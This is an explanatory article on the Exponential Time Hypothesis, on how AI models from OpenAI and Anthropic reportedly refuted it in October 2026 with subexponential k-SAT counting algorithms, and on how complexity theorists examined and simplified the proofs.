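# How complexity theorists reacted when AI models refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in 2026

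## What was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and why did theorists rely on it?

The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is a conjecture about how long any computer program must take, in the worst case, to solve a logic problem called 3-SAT. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi of the University of California, San Diego put it forward in 1999. Over the next 27 years, other complexity theorists, who study how much time and memory it takes to solve problems, assumed ETH in a large body of results. On 26 October 2026, the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof, found by an AI model, that ETH is false.

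Both companies also supplied their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. A human reader still has to check that the theorem stated in Lean matches the one in the paper.

### 3-SAT, NP and P

A 3-SAT formula is built from variables that can each be true or false. Its parts are clauses, and each clause joins at most three variables or their negations by OR. A setting of the variables satisfies the formula if it makes at least one item true in every clause. The problem is to decide whether any such setting exists. Here is a formula with three variables and four clauses:

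(x OR y OR z) AND (not-x OR not-y OR z) AND (x OR not-y OR not-z) AND (not-x OR y OR not-z)

Three variables have eight possible settings, and each clause rules out one. The first clause fails only when x, y and z are all false, the second only when z alone is false, the third only when x alone is false, and the fourth only when y alone is false. Four settings remain, including the one with all three variables true, so the formula is satisfiable. A formula containing all eight possible three-item clauses on x, y and z would have no satisfying setting.

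With n variables there are 2^n settings, so each extra variable doubles the number. At n = 100 there are about 10^30, and a machine that tested a billion billion settings a second would need about 40,000 years to try them all. Practical programs often solve much larger formulas quickly because formulas that come up in practice tend to have helpful structure. ETH is about the worst case, where a program can't rely on such structure.

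One pass through the clauses is enough to check a proposed setting, so checking takes polynomial time, a running time that grows like n, n^2 or some other fixed power of the input's size. Problems whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time form the class NP. 3-SAT is NP-complete, which means that every problem in NP has a reduction to it. A reduction translates one problem into another, so that an algorithm for the second solves the first. 2-SAT, in which clauses may have only two items, has a polynomial-time algorithm, but nobody has found one for 3-SAT.

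P is the class of problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT would, through the reductions, give one for every problem in NP, so P would equal NP. Most theorists believe that P ≠ NP, but no one has proved it. The events of October 2026 did not settle the question. Cook (2026) pointed out the next day, in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, that as far as anyone knows, 3-SAT still takes more than polynomial time.

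### How fast the human algorithms had become

Beating 2^n is possible. Liu (2018), in *Chain, Generalization of Covering Code, and Deterministic Algorithm for k-SAT*, credits Monien and Speckenmeyer with the first algorithm that provably did so, in 1985. It fixes variables one after another and simplifies as it goes, and on 3-SAT it takes time 1.619^n. (Running times in this field usually leave out polynomial factors, which matter little beside the exponential.)

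Two randomized algorithms from the end of the 1990s did much better. Schöning's algorithm starts from a random setting, picks a clause that the setting doesn't satisfy, flips one of that clause's variables at random, and repeats. If it hasn't found a solution after a number of steps proportional to n, it restarts from a new random setting. The expected time is (4/3)^n.

The other algorithm is PPSZ, named after Paturi, Pudlák, Saks and Zane. It goes through the variables in random order. If a small group of clauses forces the current variable's value, PPSZ uses that value; otherwise it tosses a coin. As *PPSZ is better than you think* (Scheder, 2022) explains, when a formula has exactly one satisfying setting, a run succeeds if every coin toss comes out right, so each forced variable doubles the chance of success. The original analysis showed that in 3-SAT a variable is forced with probability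 at least 2 − 2 ln 2, about 0.614. PPSZ therefore tosses coins for at most about 0.386n variables on average, and roughly 2^(0.386n) = 1.307^n runs will find the solution.

The early analysis of PPSZ was much weaker for formulas with many solutions, until Hertli's *3-SAT Faster and Simpler* (2011) closed the gap. Progress nearly stopped after that. *A Better Analysis For PPSZ For 3-SAT* (Jiang and Cai, July 2026) set the last record before the refutation, lowering the base from 1.307031594 to 1.307031578 by analysing the same algorithm more closely.

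| Year | Algorithm | Base c in the time c^n, for any 3-SAT formula |
|---|---|---|
| | Exhaustive search | 2 |
| 1985 | Monien and Speckenmeyer | 1.619 |
| 1998 | PPSZ, first analysis | 1.3633 |
| 1999 | Schöning | 1.33334 |
| 2004 | Iwama and Tamaki (Schöning's method with PPSZ) | 1.32373 |
| 2011 | Hertli's version of PPSZ | 1.30704 |
| 2026 | Jiang and Cai | 1.307031578 |

Algorithms that use no randomness lagged a little behind; Liu brought their base down to 1.32793.

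At n = 100, 1.307^n is about 4 × 10^11, compared with 10^30 for exhaustive search. But every entry has the form c^n with c fixed, so adding ten variables always multiplies the time by the same factor, about 14.5 for PPSZ. In a subexponential algorithm, which runs in time 2^(o(n)), that factor would approach 1 as n grew.

The algorithms for k-SAT, in which a clause may have up to k items, get slower as k grows. The base of PPSZ's running time rises from 1.307 at k = 3 to 1.469, 1.569 and 1.638 at k = 4, 5 and 6. For large k, Scheder notes, the leading algorithms all take time of the form 2^(n(1 − c/k)), with c equal to about 1.44 for Schöning's and 1.64 for PPSZ. A different approach, based on polynomials, gives the same form. As k grows, the saving c/k approaches zero and the running time approaches 2^n.

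### The two hypotheses

These improvements raised the question of whether the base could be brought arbitrarily close to 1 or whether there was a limit above 1. ETH is the conjecture that there is a limit, meaning that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time at least 2^(cn). The conjecture doesn't specify c, so either 0.386 or 0.000001 would satisfy it.

The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) is the conjecture that for every e above 0, there is some clause length k for which k-SAT cannot be solved in time 2^((1−e)n). Under SETH, an algorithm might save 10% of the exponent on 3-SAT, or on 50-SAT, but no fixed percentage saving would be possible for every k.

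Paturi's lecture slides *Genesis of ETH and SETH* (2018) put both hypotheses into one notation. Let s_k be the greatest lower bound of the numbers d for which some algorithm solves k-SAT in time 2^(dn). The PPSZ algorithm shows that s_3 is at most 0.386. ETH is the claim that s_3 > 0, and SETH is the claim that s_k tends to 1 as k grows. Impagliazzo and Paturi proved in 1999 that if ETH is true, s_k must increase infinitely often as k grows. That accounts for some of the observed slowdown with longer clauses. SETH is a stronger claim, because s_k could keep increasing and still level off below 1, for example at 0.9.

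Some authors define ETH a little differently, as the claim that no single algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(o(n)). This version is slightly weaker, because there could in principle be an endless series of algorithms with exponents 0.1n, 0.01n, 0.001n and so on, but no single algorithm that does as well as all of them. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes both versions by giving a single algorithm that runs in time 2^(o(n)).

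Both hypotheses are much stronger than P ≠ NP. If P ≠ NP, then 3-SAT has no polynomial-time algorithm, but it could still have a 2^(√n)-time algorithm, which is far slower than polynomial time and far faster than 2^(cn) for any fixed c > 0. Such an algorithm would refute ETH without refuting P ≠ NP. ETH implies P ≠ NP, because 2^(cn) eventually outgrows every polynomial.

In 1990, before ETH, Stearns and Hunt proposed a Satisfiability Hypothesis about how exponential an NP-complete problem is. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) restates it as follows: no algorithm can decide satisfiability in time 2^(L^(1−e)) for any fixed e above 0, where L is the length of the whole formula and clauses may be of any size. This is a weaker claim than ETH, since it allows a time such as 2^(L/log L). ETH was more precise, and it expressed running time in terms of the number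 of variables, which matched how people designed algorithms.

### The sparsification lemma

That choice of measure created a difficulty, because textbook reductions from 3-SAT usually produce something whose size depends on the number of clauses, m, which can be much larger than the number of variables, n. With 100 variables there are about 1.3 million different three-item clauses, and in general m can grow like n^3. An increase from n to n^3 does not matter when the only question is whether the time is polynomial, but it greatly weakens any exponential lower bound that the reduction gives.

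Impagliazzo, Paturi and Zane (1998) had found the remedy a year before ETH appeared in print, in *Which Problems Have Strongly Exponential Complexity?*, and published the full version under the same title in 2001. They proved the sparsification lemma: for every e > 0 and every k, there is a constant C such that any k-SAT formula on n variables is equivalent to an OR of at most 2^(en) k-SAT formulas, each with at most Cn clauses. The original formula is therefore satisfiable exactly when at least one of these formulas is. An algorithm can list them all in time 2^(en), up to a polynomial factor.

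The method branches on parts that many clauses share. Suppose a formula contains (x OR y OR z) and (x OR v OR w). If x is true, both clauses are satisfied. If x is false, they shrink to (y OR z) and (v OR w). Impagliazzo and colleagues look for large families of clauses that share a part, which they call the heart, and split the formula in two. One branch adds the heart as a new clause, which makes the family redundant. The other assumes that the heart is false and reduces each clause in the family to what remains, called a petal. When no large family remains, the formula is sparse and the branching stops.

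The algorithm ends with few formulas because petal branches are rare. Any chain of branchings has length proportional to n, since branching cannot keep adding new short clauses forever. A petal branch creates many short clauses at once, so only a small fraction of the steps in a chain can be petal branches. There are fewer than 2^(en) ways to place these few steps among the many heart branches, provided the families are large enough before the algorithm branches on them. But the constant C grows quickly as e shrinks.

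A version of the lemma that gave one sparse formula in polynomial time, instead of a list in 2^(en) time, probably can't be proved. According to the lecture notes for MIT's *Fine-Grained Algorithms and Complexity* (2020), it would imply things about the class NP that theorists do not believe.

The lemma also gives the proof that SETH implies ETH, which is not obvious, since SETH concerns long clauses and ETH only short ones. Suppose ETH is false, so that for every d above 0 some algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(dn). Take any k-SAT formula and sparsify it. Then cut each long clause into short ones with the help of new variables. For example, (a OR b OR c OR d OR e) becomes

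(a OR b OR p) AND (not-p OR c OR q) AND (not-q OR d OR e)

where p and q appear nowhere else. A clause of length k needs k − 3 new variables. There are only Cn clauses after sparsification, so the new formula has at most kCn variables, still proportional to n. The supposed fast algorithm for 3-SAT handles each formula on the list in time 2^(dkCn), and the whole list in 2^((e + dkC)n). Choose e as small as desired; that fixes C; then choose d small enough that dkC is tiny as well. So k-SAT, too, has algorithms with arbitrarily small exponents, and this holds for every k. All the numbers s_k are 0, they do not tend to 1, and SETH is false. Without sparsification the number of new variables could have been of order n^k, and the argument would have collapsed.

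### A conditional lower bound from start to finish

A conditional lower bound is a proof that solving a problem takes at least a certain amount of time if some unproved hypothesis is true. The standard classroom example concerns Independent Set, the problem of deciding whether a network has m nodes, no two of which are joined by an edge.

The reduction from 3-SAT makes one node for each item in each clause. It joins the three nodes of each clause into a triangle and joins every node for a variable to every node for that variable's negation. The four-clause formula above becomes four triangles with 12 nodes, and the question becomes whether the graph has four nodes with no edges between them.

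The graph does have four nodes with no edges between them. Setting all variables to true satisfies every clause, so we can pick one true item from each: x from the first, z from the second, x from the third, and y from the fourth. These items lie in different triangles and no two contradict each other, so no edge connects them. Conversely, any four nodes with no edges between them must come from four different triangles and can't include both a variable and its negation, so making all four items true satisfies the formula.

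A formula with m clauses gives a graph with N = 3m nodes. Suppose Independent Set could be solved in time 2^(dN) for every d above 0. Applying such an algorithm directly would solve 3-SAT in time 2^(3dm), but m can be of order n^3, so this would not contradict ETH. By this argument, ETH implies only that Independent Set needs time about 2^(cN^(1/3)).

Sparsifying first gives at most 2^(en) formulas with Cn clauses each, and so at most 2^(en) graphs with 3Cn nodes each. If Independent Set on N nodes can be solved in time 2^(dN), the total time is 2^((e + 3dC)n). To get this down to 2^(gn) for a target g, we can set e = g/2, take the C that the lemma gives for that e, and set d = g/(6C), so that e and 3dC are both g/2. Since g can be arbitrarily small, ETH would be false if Independent Set could be solved this fast for every d above 0. So if ETH is true, Independent Set needs time 2^(cN) for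 some c above 0, and exhaustive search over sets of nodes is optimal except for the constant in the exponent.

The strength of the bound thus depends on how much the reduction inflates the problem. Brunner and colleagues list many cases. The reduction to Planar 3-SAT, in which the formula must correspond to a drawing without crossing lines, squares the size. An algorithm for Planar 3-SAT that takes time 2^(o(√N)) would therefore solve ordinary 3-SAT in time 2^(o(n)), so ETH rules out only algorithms that fast. A reduction to Terrain Guarding, the problem of placing as few guards as possible to watch over a skyline, cubes the size, so the square root in the bound becomes a cube root. Some of these weaker bounds are tight, since many planar problems have algorithms that take time 2^(O(√N)).

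### Why so much came to rest on it

Theorists relied on such assumptions because the field lacks the tools to prove strong lower bounds outright, as Lance Fortnow explained in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. They usually assumed P ≠ NP, but that assumption is too weak to settle whether a problem needs 2^n time or only 2^(√n), or whether a problem already in P needs n^2 time. They could use ETH and SETH to address both questions.

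Another advantage of ETH was that it covered many problems at once. Impagliazzo and colleagues showed that if any one of 3-SAT, graph colouring with three colours, Independent Set, Clique or Vertex Cover has a subexponential algorithm, then they all do. Someone who doubted ETH had to believe that decades of separate work on all these problems had missed something. Paturi argued that the hypothesis should also explain the running times people had found, ideally with matching lower bounds, and he called this its "explanatory burden". By 2018 he could fill several slides with such matches. One well-known case is the search for a clique of k nodes, all joined to each other, in a graph of n nodes. Trying every group of k nodes takes time of order n^k, and under ETH no algorithm can reduce the exponent to a vanishing fraction of k.

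Theorists also applied SETH to problems that computers already solve fairly quickly, which gave rise to much of fine-grained complexity, the study of exact running times such as n^2 versus n^1.9. The standard starting point is the orthogonal vectors problem, which is to find, among N vectors of zeros and ones, two that never have a 1 in the same position. Comparing all pairs takes about N^2 steps. The reduction from k-SAT sparsifies the formula, splits its n variables into two halves and lists the 2^(n/2) settings of each half. Each half-setting becomes a vector with one position per clause, holding a 0 if the half-setting satisfies that clause and a 1 otherwise. Two vectors from different lists are orthogonal exactly when their half-settings together satisfy every clause. Since N is about 2^(n/2), an algorithm with time N^(2−e) would solve k-SAT in about 2^((1−e/2)n) for every k, and SETH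 would be false. Further reductions showed that SETH also implies that the old quadratic method is essentially the best possible for edit distance, the number of single-letter changes needed to turn one text into another.

Brunner and colleagues estimated that "hundreds if not thousands" of lower bounds in the literature depend on ETH. The direct evidence for ETH was mostly that good researchers had tried for decades to find faster algorithms for 3-SAT and got no further than 1.307^n. ETH's usefulness in organising the field was not evidence that it was true. Fortnow wrote in 2016 that theorists could not be completely confident of assumptions as strong as SETH, though he thought a disproof unlikely in the near future. In July 2026 Jiang and Cai still called it the accepted view that 3-SAT has no subexponential algorithm.

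## What did the AI models prove, and how does the algorithm work?

OpenAI and Anthropic both date the discovery to 16 October 2026, ten days before they announced it. According to Anthropic, an internal Claude research model found the core of its algorithm that day, using 14 million output tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and no human input. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. The company posted the paper on the preprint site Hexagon, where its entry has the labels "Primarily AI-generated text" and "Human understanding: some parts".

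OpenAI also used an internal model. *OpenAI公布数学、计算机和物理学3项新发现* (张, 2026) reports the company's statement that the model found a disproof in ordinary mathematical language on 16 October and that the Lean version followed a day later. OpenAI's 26 October announcement, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, also covered a result on the Kakeya conjecture in mathematics and one in particle physics. OpenAI described the manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and asked outside experts to help turn them into understanding. For the ETH proof, those experts were Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT.

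Anthropic's paper came later the same day, with a Hexagon timestamp that corresponds to 10:12 p.m. in California. Anthropic described OpenAI's result as similar, independent and concurrent.

### The theorem

Lance Fortnow summarised OpenAI's theorem two days later in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). For every fixed k, an algorithm can count the satisfying settings of any k-SAT formula with n variables and m clauses in time

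(n + m)^(O(1)) · 2^(O(n log log n / √(log n)))

The O in the second exponent stands for a constant factor that may depend on k. The algorithm is deterministic, meaning it uses no randomness, and it needs only polynomial memory. A second part of the theorem removes the log log n factor when the number of clauses is at most a fixed multiple of n. The Lean version has a weaker but still subexponential bound, as Szeider confirmed in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*.

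Anthropic's bound has the same form. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) gives both parts of the main theorem. The running time is 2^(O(k^2 n log log n / √(log n))) in terms of the number of variables n, and 2^(O(km / √(log m))) in terms of the number of clauses m.

Such a time is subexponential if its exponent divided by n goes to zero as n grows. That quotient is a constant C times log log n / √(log n), or C times log u / √u, where u = log n. With natural logarithms, log u / √u is 0.46 at u = 100, 0.09 at u = 10,000 and 0.014 at u = 1,000,000. The square root outgrows the logarithm, so the quotient goes to zero whatever C is.

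The factor (n + m)^(O(1)) makes no difference. There are fewer than (2n + 1)^k different clauses with at most k items, so for fixed k this factor is polynomial in n and adds only a constant multiple of log n to the exponent.

For every constant c > 0, the new algorithm takes less than 2^(cn) time once n is large enough, so ETH is false. The theorem covers every k, so in Paturi's notation every s_k is 0, which also refutes SETH directly.

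Since u is the logarithm of n, the fraction shrinks very slowly. For u to reach 10,000, n must have more than 4,300 digits, and the proofs guarantee no speed-up on any formula that a computer could store. The exponent also stays above n^0.99 for large n, because √(log n) grows more slowly than any power of n. The algorithm's running time is therefore only just below the exponential times that ETH describes.

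Both companies' algorithms count satisfying settings, although ETH is only about deciding whether one exists. Counting is at least as hard, since a formula is satisfiable exactly when the count is above zero. The theorem also refutes the counting version of ETH, which was the safer of the two conjectures. Solving the harder problem led to a faster decision algorithm because both algorithms rely on subtraction and other algebra that works on counts but not on yes-or-no answers.

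### OpenAI's algorithm: reading the count off a curve

OpenAI's paper contains two kinds of algorithm. An appendix proves the bound above by combining tables of numbers along a network, which the next part of this section covers with Anthropic's algorithm. The main text uses interpolation, which means recovering a curve from a few of its values. This method has a slightly worse exponent, n (log log n)^2 / √(log n), but is easier to follow. Dias and Lima (2026) explain it in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* with an example small enough to check by hand.

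The method starts by writing the number of satisfying settings as an arithmetic formula, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The clause (a OR b) gets the score 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), which is 1 if the setting satisfies the clause and 0 if it doesn't. The product of all the clause scores is 1 for a satisfying setting and 0 for any other, so adding up these products over all 2^n settings gives the count.

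This sum would be much easier to compute if the variables fell into separate groups. Suppose a formula has 100 variables in two groups of 50, and no clause contains variables from both. You could count the satisfying settings of each half separately and multiply the two counts. That takes 2 × 2^50 trials instead of 2^100. Hard formulas don't split this way. In a random formula, a large share of the clauses contain variables from different groups, however you divide the variables. Mathematicians call such a highly connected network an expander.

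OpenAI's method gets around this by changing the formula gradually. It introduces a number T, which Dias and Lima compare to a dial, and replaces the variables in each clause with mixtures that depend on T. At T = 0, each mixture is the original variable. At certain other values of T, the formula splits into groups that the algorithm can count almost separately. The total is a polynomial in T, so the algorithm computes it at values where counting is easy and uses the results to work out the total at T = 0, where counting is hard.

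In Dias and Lima's example the formula is

(x OR y) AND (y OR z)

Five of the eight settings of x, y and z satisfy the formula: the four in which y is true, and the one in which y is false but x and z are true. The two clauses share y, so the formula doesn't split into independent parts.

The next step replaces y with (1 − T)y + Tz in the second clause only. If z = 1, the second clause scores 1 whatever y is, and three of the four settings of x and y satisfy the first clause, so this case contributes 3 to the total. If z = 0, the second clause scores (1 − T)y, so only the two settings with y = 1 contribute, adding 2(1 − T). The total is therefore 5 − 2T.

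At T = 1 the second clause becomes (z OR z), which no longer contains y. The formula therefore splits into a group {x, y}, with three satisfying settings, and a group {z}, with one. Multiplying these counts gives 3, the value of 5 − 2T at T = 1. One value doesn't determine a straight line, so the algorithm also needs the slope.

The slope is harder to find because the formula splits only at exactly T = 1. At that point, the second clause's score changes at the rate (z − y)(1 − z), which involves both groups. This expands to z(1 − z) − y(1 − z). Since z is 0 or 1, the first term is always 0, which leaves −y(1 − z), a factor from the first group times a factor from the second. The first group has two satisfying settings with y = 1 and the second has one with z = 0, so the slope is −2 × 1 = −2. The line has height 3 at T = 1, so its height at T = 0 is 3 + 2 = 5, the correct count.

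### From three variables to n

For a large formula, the curve is no longer a straight line. Determining a polynomial of degree d takes d + 1 facts, where a fact can be a value, a slope, the rate at which the slope changes, and so on. OpenAI's method limits d by first ensuring that every variable occurs at most three times, so n variables have at most 3n occurrences. If the mixtures have degree at most R in T, each occurrence adds at most R to the curve's degree, which is therefore at most 3nR.

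Getting any k-SAT formula into this shape takes two steps. The first is the sparsification lemma of Impagliazzo, Paturi and Zane, in a version that keeps the total count correct. So one of the main tools for deriving consequences from ETH also helped to refute it. The second step replaces a variable that occurs s times by s copies, with one copy in each place, and adds the clauses

(not-x1 OR x2) AND (not-x2 OR x3) AND … AND (not-xs OR x1)

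If any copy is true, the next one around the circle must also be true, so all the copies agree and the number of satisfying settings stays the same. Each copy occurs once in an original clause and twice in the circle.

The algorithm can replace one formula with another because it only has to preserve the number of satisfying settings. *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #SAT* (2026) describes a related task, interactive proofs, where preserving the count isn't enough because the prover has to evaluate one particular polynomial built from the formula. Writing a formula down twice doesn't change its satisfying settings, but it squares the polynomial, so the prover can't replace a formula that has many clauses with a more convenient one.

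Hard formulas also don't split as cleanly as the toy example did. The weight of a variable in its own place is a polynomial in T that equals 1 at T = 0. A polynomial of degree R can be zero at no more than R values of T, so each link between groups can disappear at only a few values. At most values of T, most of the links remain.

OpenAI's method handles the remaining links by summarizing them. In the mixtures, a clause depends on variables outside its own group only through a few totals, such as how many variables in a certain set are true. A set of ten variables can be assigned in 1,024 ways but has only 11 possible totals. For each possible total, the algorithm counts each group separately and multiplies the counts, as before, then adds up the results. This saves a lot of computation as long as many clauses share the same totals.

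At each dial position the algorithm therefore has three costs: going through the settings of a single group, going through the possible values of the summaries, and computing the slopes and higher rates of change. Smaller groups need more summaries, and using fewer dial positions means computing more rates of change at each one. Dias and Lima give the sizes with which OpenAI's paper balances these costs. With u again for log n, and leaving out constant factors:

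- The variables form about √u / (log u)^2 groups. Going through the settings of one group costs 2 to the power n (log u)^2 / √u.
- There are about n (log u)^2 / u^(3/2) summaries. Each takes up to a small power of n different values, so it adds at most a multiple of u to the exponent. All together, they again cost 2 to the power n (log u)^2 / √u.
- The mixtures have degree about √u, and the dial has about u / log u positions. Dividing the degree of the curve, 3n√u, among the positions leaves about q = 3n log u / √u rates of change at each. Computing them involves going through sets of up to q variables out of n. The number of such sets is roughly 2 to the power q log(n/q). Since n/q is close to √u, its logarithm is about half of log u, and the exponent comes to n (log u)^2 / √u once more.

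All three exponents are a vanishing fraction of n. Most of the work went into keeping them all small at once. Dias and Lima consider the construction of mixtures and groups that achieve this to be the technical core of OpenAI's sixty-page proof.

The version described so far gives the exponent n (log log n)^2 / √(log n) only if the number of clauses is at most a fixed multiple of n. For other formulas, the less time sparsification is allowed, the more clauses per variable it leaves and the more copies there are. This raises the exponent for general 3-SAT to n (log log n)^4 / (log n)^(1/6), which would still have been enough to refute ETH. To get the better bound for all formulas, OpenAI's paper replaces the clauses with parity checks, equations that test whether an even number of clauses in a given list fail. The design of these checks comes from error-correcting codes.

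Dias and Lima also proved that there is a limit to how much the version with clauses can be improved. Each weight can vanish at only a few dial positions, so at some position few links disappear, and that position takes a long time to process. On random 3-SAT formulas with more than three clauses per variable, this version almost always takes time at least 2^(c√n) for some c above 0. The argument doesn't apply to the version with parity checks or to the algorithm in the appendix.

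### Anthropic's algorithm: a network of tables

Anthropic's algorithm has no dial. It reduces counting to a problem about tables that Majdoddin calls the clique sum.

A formula can be turned into tables by sorting its clauses into K batches, using copies of variables, as above, so that no variable occurs in more than two batches. Each batch gets a table with one entry for every setting of the variables it shares with other batches. The entry is the number of ways to set the batch's remaining variables so that all its clauses hold. Multiplying the matching entries from all K tables for each setting of the shared variables, then adding up the products, gives the number of satisfying settings of the whole formula. Every batch may share variables with every other, just as every node in a clique is joined to every other.

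With three batches, this is a familiar problem. If the variables shared by each pair have N possible settings, the tables are three N × N matrices A, B and C, and the count is the sum of A[i,j] · B[j,k] · C[k,i] over all i, j and k. Adding the terms one at a time takes N^3 steps. Multiplying A and B first merges two tables into one, and with fast matrix multiplication this takes fewer than N^2.4 steps.

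With more batches, one can keep merging tables in pairs until only one is left. But the intermediate tables get very big, because a merged table needs an entry for every setting of the variables it shares with the remaining tables. When K is large, every order of merging produces a table that covers about 4/9 of all the shared variables. That puts a fixed fraction in the exponent, so merging in one fixed order can't refute ETH.

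Anthropic's algorithm avoids a fixed order by using signed sums. Give each of two batches its own copy of a shared variable, a and b, and add a test that is 1 if a = b and 0 otherwise. The test is equal to

½ (1 + (−1)^a (−1)^b)

In the first term of this expression, a and b don't appear, and in the second they appear in separate factors. This removes the link between the two batches, but there are now two terms to compute instead of one. Doing this to every shared variable would double the number of terms each time, and computing them all would be no faster than exhaustive search.

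The algorithm rewrites the tests for many variables together as a sum of terms with plus and minus signs. Each term keeps some of the links and takes little computation if the algorithm merges the tables in an order suited to that term. The terms add up to exactly the right answer.

The gain first appears with four batches. These form six pairs, so adding up all terms individually takes N^6 steps. Majdoddin notes that every method that merges in a fixed order takes at least N^4 steps, as does every method of another standard kind, which breaks the sum into products of simpler expressions. One round of the signed-sum construction takes about N^3.93 steps with the best known matrix multiplication, and about N^3.83 if matrix multiplication is as fast as it could possibly be. The construction uses the eight-square identity, an old algebraic result that the product of two sums of eight squares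 is also a sum of eight squares. The identity comes from the octonions, a system of eight-dimensional numbers, and Anthropic's bibliography includes several works on them.

The drop from 4 to 3.93 is small, but the construction can be repeated on the merged tables. Each repetition squares the number of batches the algorithm can handle and multiplies the exponent per shared variable by a constant below 1. In the version Majdoddin analyses, this constant is 1/√2, or about 0.71.

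| Levels | Number of batches, K | Exponent compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 16 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 256 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 65,536 | 0.25 |
| 5 | about 4.3 billion | 0.18 |

The table leaves out constant overheads, which are large in practice, but it shows where the square root in the theorem comes from. After L levels, K is 2^(2^L), so the base-2 logarithm of K is 2^L. The exponent has shrunk by a factor of (√2)^L, which is the square root of that logarithm. If K grows like a fixed power of the number of clauses m, then log K is proportional to log m, and the exponent is proportional to m / √(log m). If a formula has too many clauses, the algorithm sparsifies it first. Majdoddin attributes the extra log log n factor in the general bound to the number of clauses per variable left after this step.

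The algorithm in the appendix of OpenAI's paper also combines tables along a network and reaches the same bound, but by a different construction. Majdoddin proved that algorithms that arrange the batches in a grid and merge them, as Anthropic's does, can't have an exponent per shared variable below 1/log K, where the logarithm is base 2. Better constructions of this kind might therefore replace √(log K) with log K, but no better. The limit doesn't cover OpenAI's algorithm.

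### Simpler proofs

Some of the earliest responses from theorists were new write-ups of the proof. Shiva Kintali posted one on 26 October, the day of the announcements, and Ryan O'Donnell of Carnegie Mellon University had posted another by the 28th. Fortnow recommended starting with O'Donnell's to understand the argument. He thought both writers were smart to aim for simplicity rather than the best bounds.

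Kintali's abstract, which Cook reprinted, shows what this means. For every fixed ε above 0, it gives a deterministic 3-SAT algorithm that takes

C_ε · (n + m + 1)^(c_ε) · 2^(εn)

steps, where C_ε and c_ε are constants that depend on ε. Kintali presents the paper as a simplified exposition of OpenAI's proof, built from sparsification, bounded occurrences, "spectral replacement" and rational interpolation. The first two are the preparatory steps described above, and interpolation is the recovery of the curve. Spectral methods study a network through the eigenvalues of a matrix, a standard way to measure how tightly knit it is, so the third ingredient presumably does the work of making the formula split.

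This theorem is enough to refute ETH as Impagliazzo and Paturi stated it, because the algorithm for any ε smaller than c contradicts the claim that 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn). OpenAI's bound specifies how the exponent shrinks as n grows, while Kintali's theorem gives a separate algorithm for each ε, with constants that may grow very quickly as ε gets smaller. Not specifying a rate makes the proof easier, since quantities such as the number of groups can stay fixed for each ε instead of growing with n at rates that must be worked out.

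*Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT $\neq$ W[1]* (2026) explains that having a separate algorithm for each ε doesn't automatically give a single 2^(o(n)) algorithm, which is needed to refute the weaker version of ETH. But knowing how the constants depend on ε makes it possible to combine the algorithms into one by letting ε decrease slowly as n grows.

The next table compares the exponents for formulas with any number of clauses, using the bounds that Dias and Lima, Majdoddin and Cook report. It leaves out constant factors.

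| Proof | Problem | Exponent of 2 in the running time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, interpolation with clauses | Counting, k-SAT | n (log log n)^(k+1) / (log n)^(1/(2k)) |
| OpenAI, interpolation with parity checks | Counting, k-SAT | n (log log n)^2 / √(log n) |
| OpenAI, appendix | Counting, k-SAT | n log log n / √(log n) |
| Anthropic | Counting, k-SAT | k^2 n log log n / √(log n) |
| Kintali | 3-SAT | εn, for each fixed ε above 0 |

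O'Donnell's exposition also includes a consequence that Bernardo Subercaseaux had noticed for nondeterministic machines, which may guess at each step and succeed if any sequence of guesses works. An ordinary machine can imitate T steps of such a machine by trying all the guesses, which takes time 2^(O(T)). The new algorithm reduces this to 2^(O(T (log log T)^3 / √(log T))) for Turing machines with several tapes, a standard abstract model of a computer. The saving therefore extends beyond k-SAT to guessing in general, although it is again very slight.

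A month after the announcements, the cryptographers Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted another proof in an 18-page report for the Electronic Colloquium on Computational Complexity. Cook (2026) drew attention to it on 28 November in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. Mazor and Pass describe their proof as an "elementary and self-contained" alternative to OpenAI's argument, which Kintali had simplified. They also used AI extensively. According to their statement, ChatGPT helped them learn about the problem, explore candidate constructions, turn proof sketches into formal arguments and write the paper, while the main ideas behind the constructions were their own.

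## How did the authors of the hypothesis respond?

Impagliazzo and Paturi agreed to examine the refutation of their conjecture. OpenAI first approached Ryan Williams, who had doubted ETH before, and Williams brought in the other two. They took no payment and signed no confidentiality agreement. Fortnow wrote on Computational Complexity on 28 October that OpenAI would "partner" with the three to verify and study the proof.

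Impagliazzo and Paturi already knew one part of the proof well, their own sparsification lemma. The rest was harder to follow. *Science* reported that the first draft was unreadable and that a rewrite took ten days, which matches the gap between the discovery and the announcement. If these are the same ten days, most of the delay came after the Lean version existed and was spent making the proof readable.

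### The open letter

The three examiners explained their role in an open letter to theoretical computer scientists, *Message to the TCS Community on ETH*. They describe OpenAI's release of the documents as still to come, so they wrote the letter before the announcement. They told colleagues that OpenAI had informed them of a "claimed refutation" and that their names might appear in connection with the release. They wanted to explain their perspective and invite others to take part.

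They wrote "claimed" in the letter before OpenAI had released its proof to the field and before Anthropic had published its own, so the word does not suggest much doubt.

The warning about their names matters more. Readers who saw those names in a company's announcement could easily have assumed that the three had already endorsed the result. The letter made clear that the examination was open to the whole field. The three also opened a public discussion site, and the plans included a virtual meeting and possibly a conference in 2027.

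### What was left to check

Impagliazzo told *Science* that the result was "not 100% certain". A computer had checked the proof line by line, but a person still has to compare the formal statement with the intended theorem. Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, called this human review the critical step.

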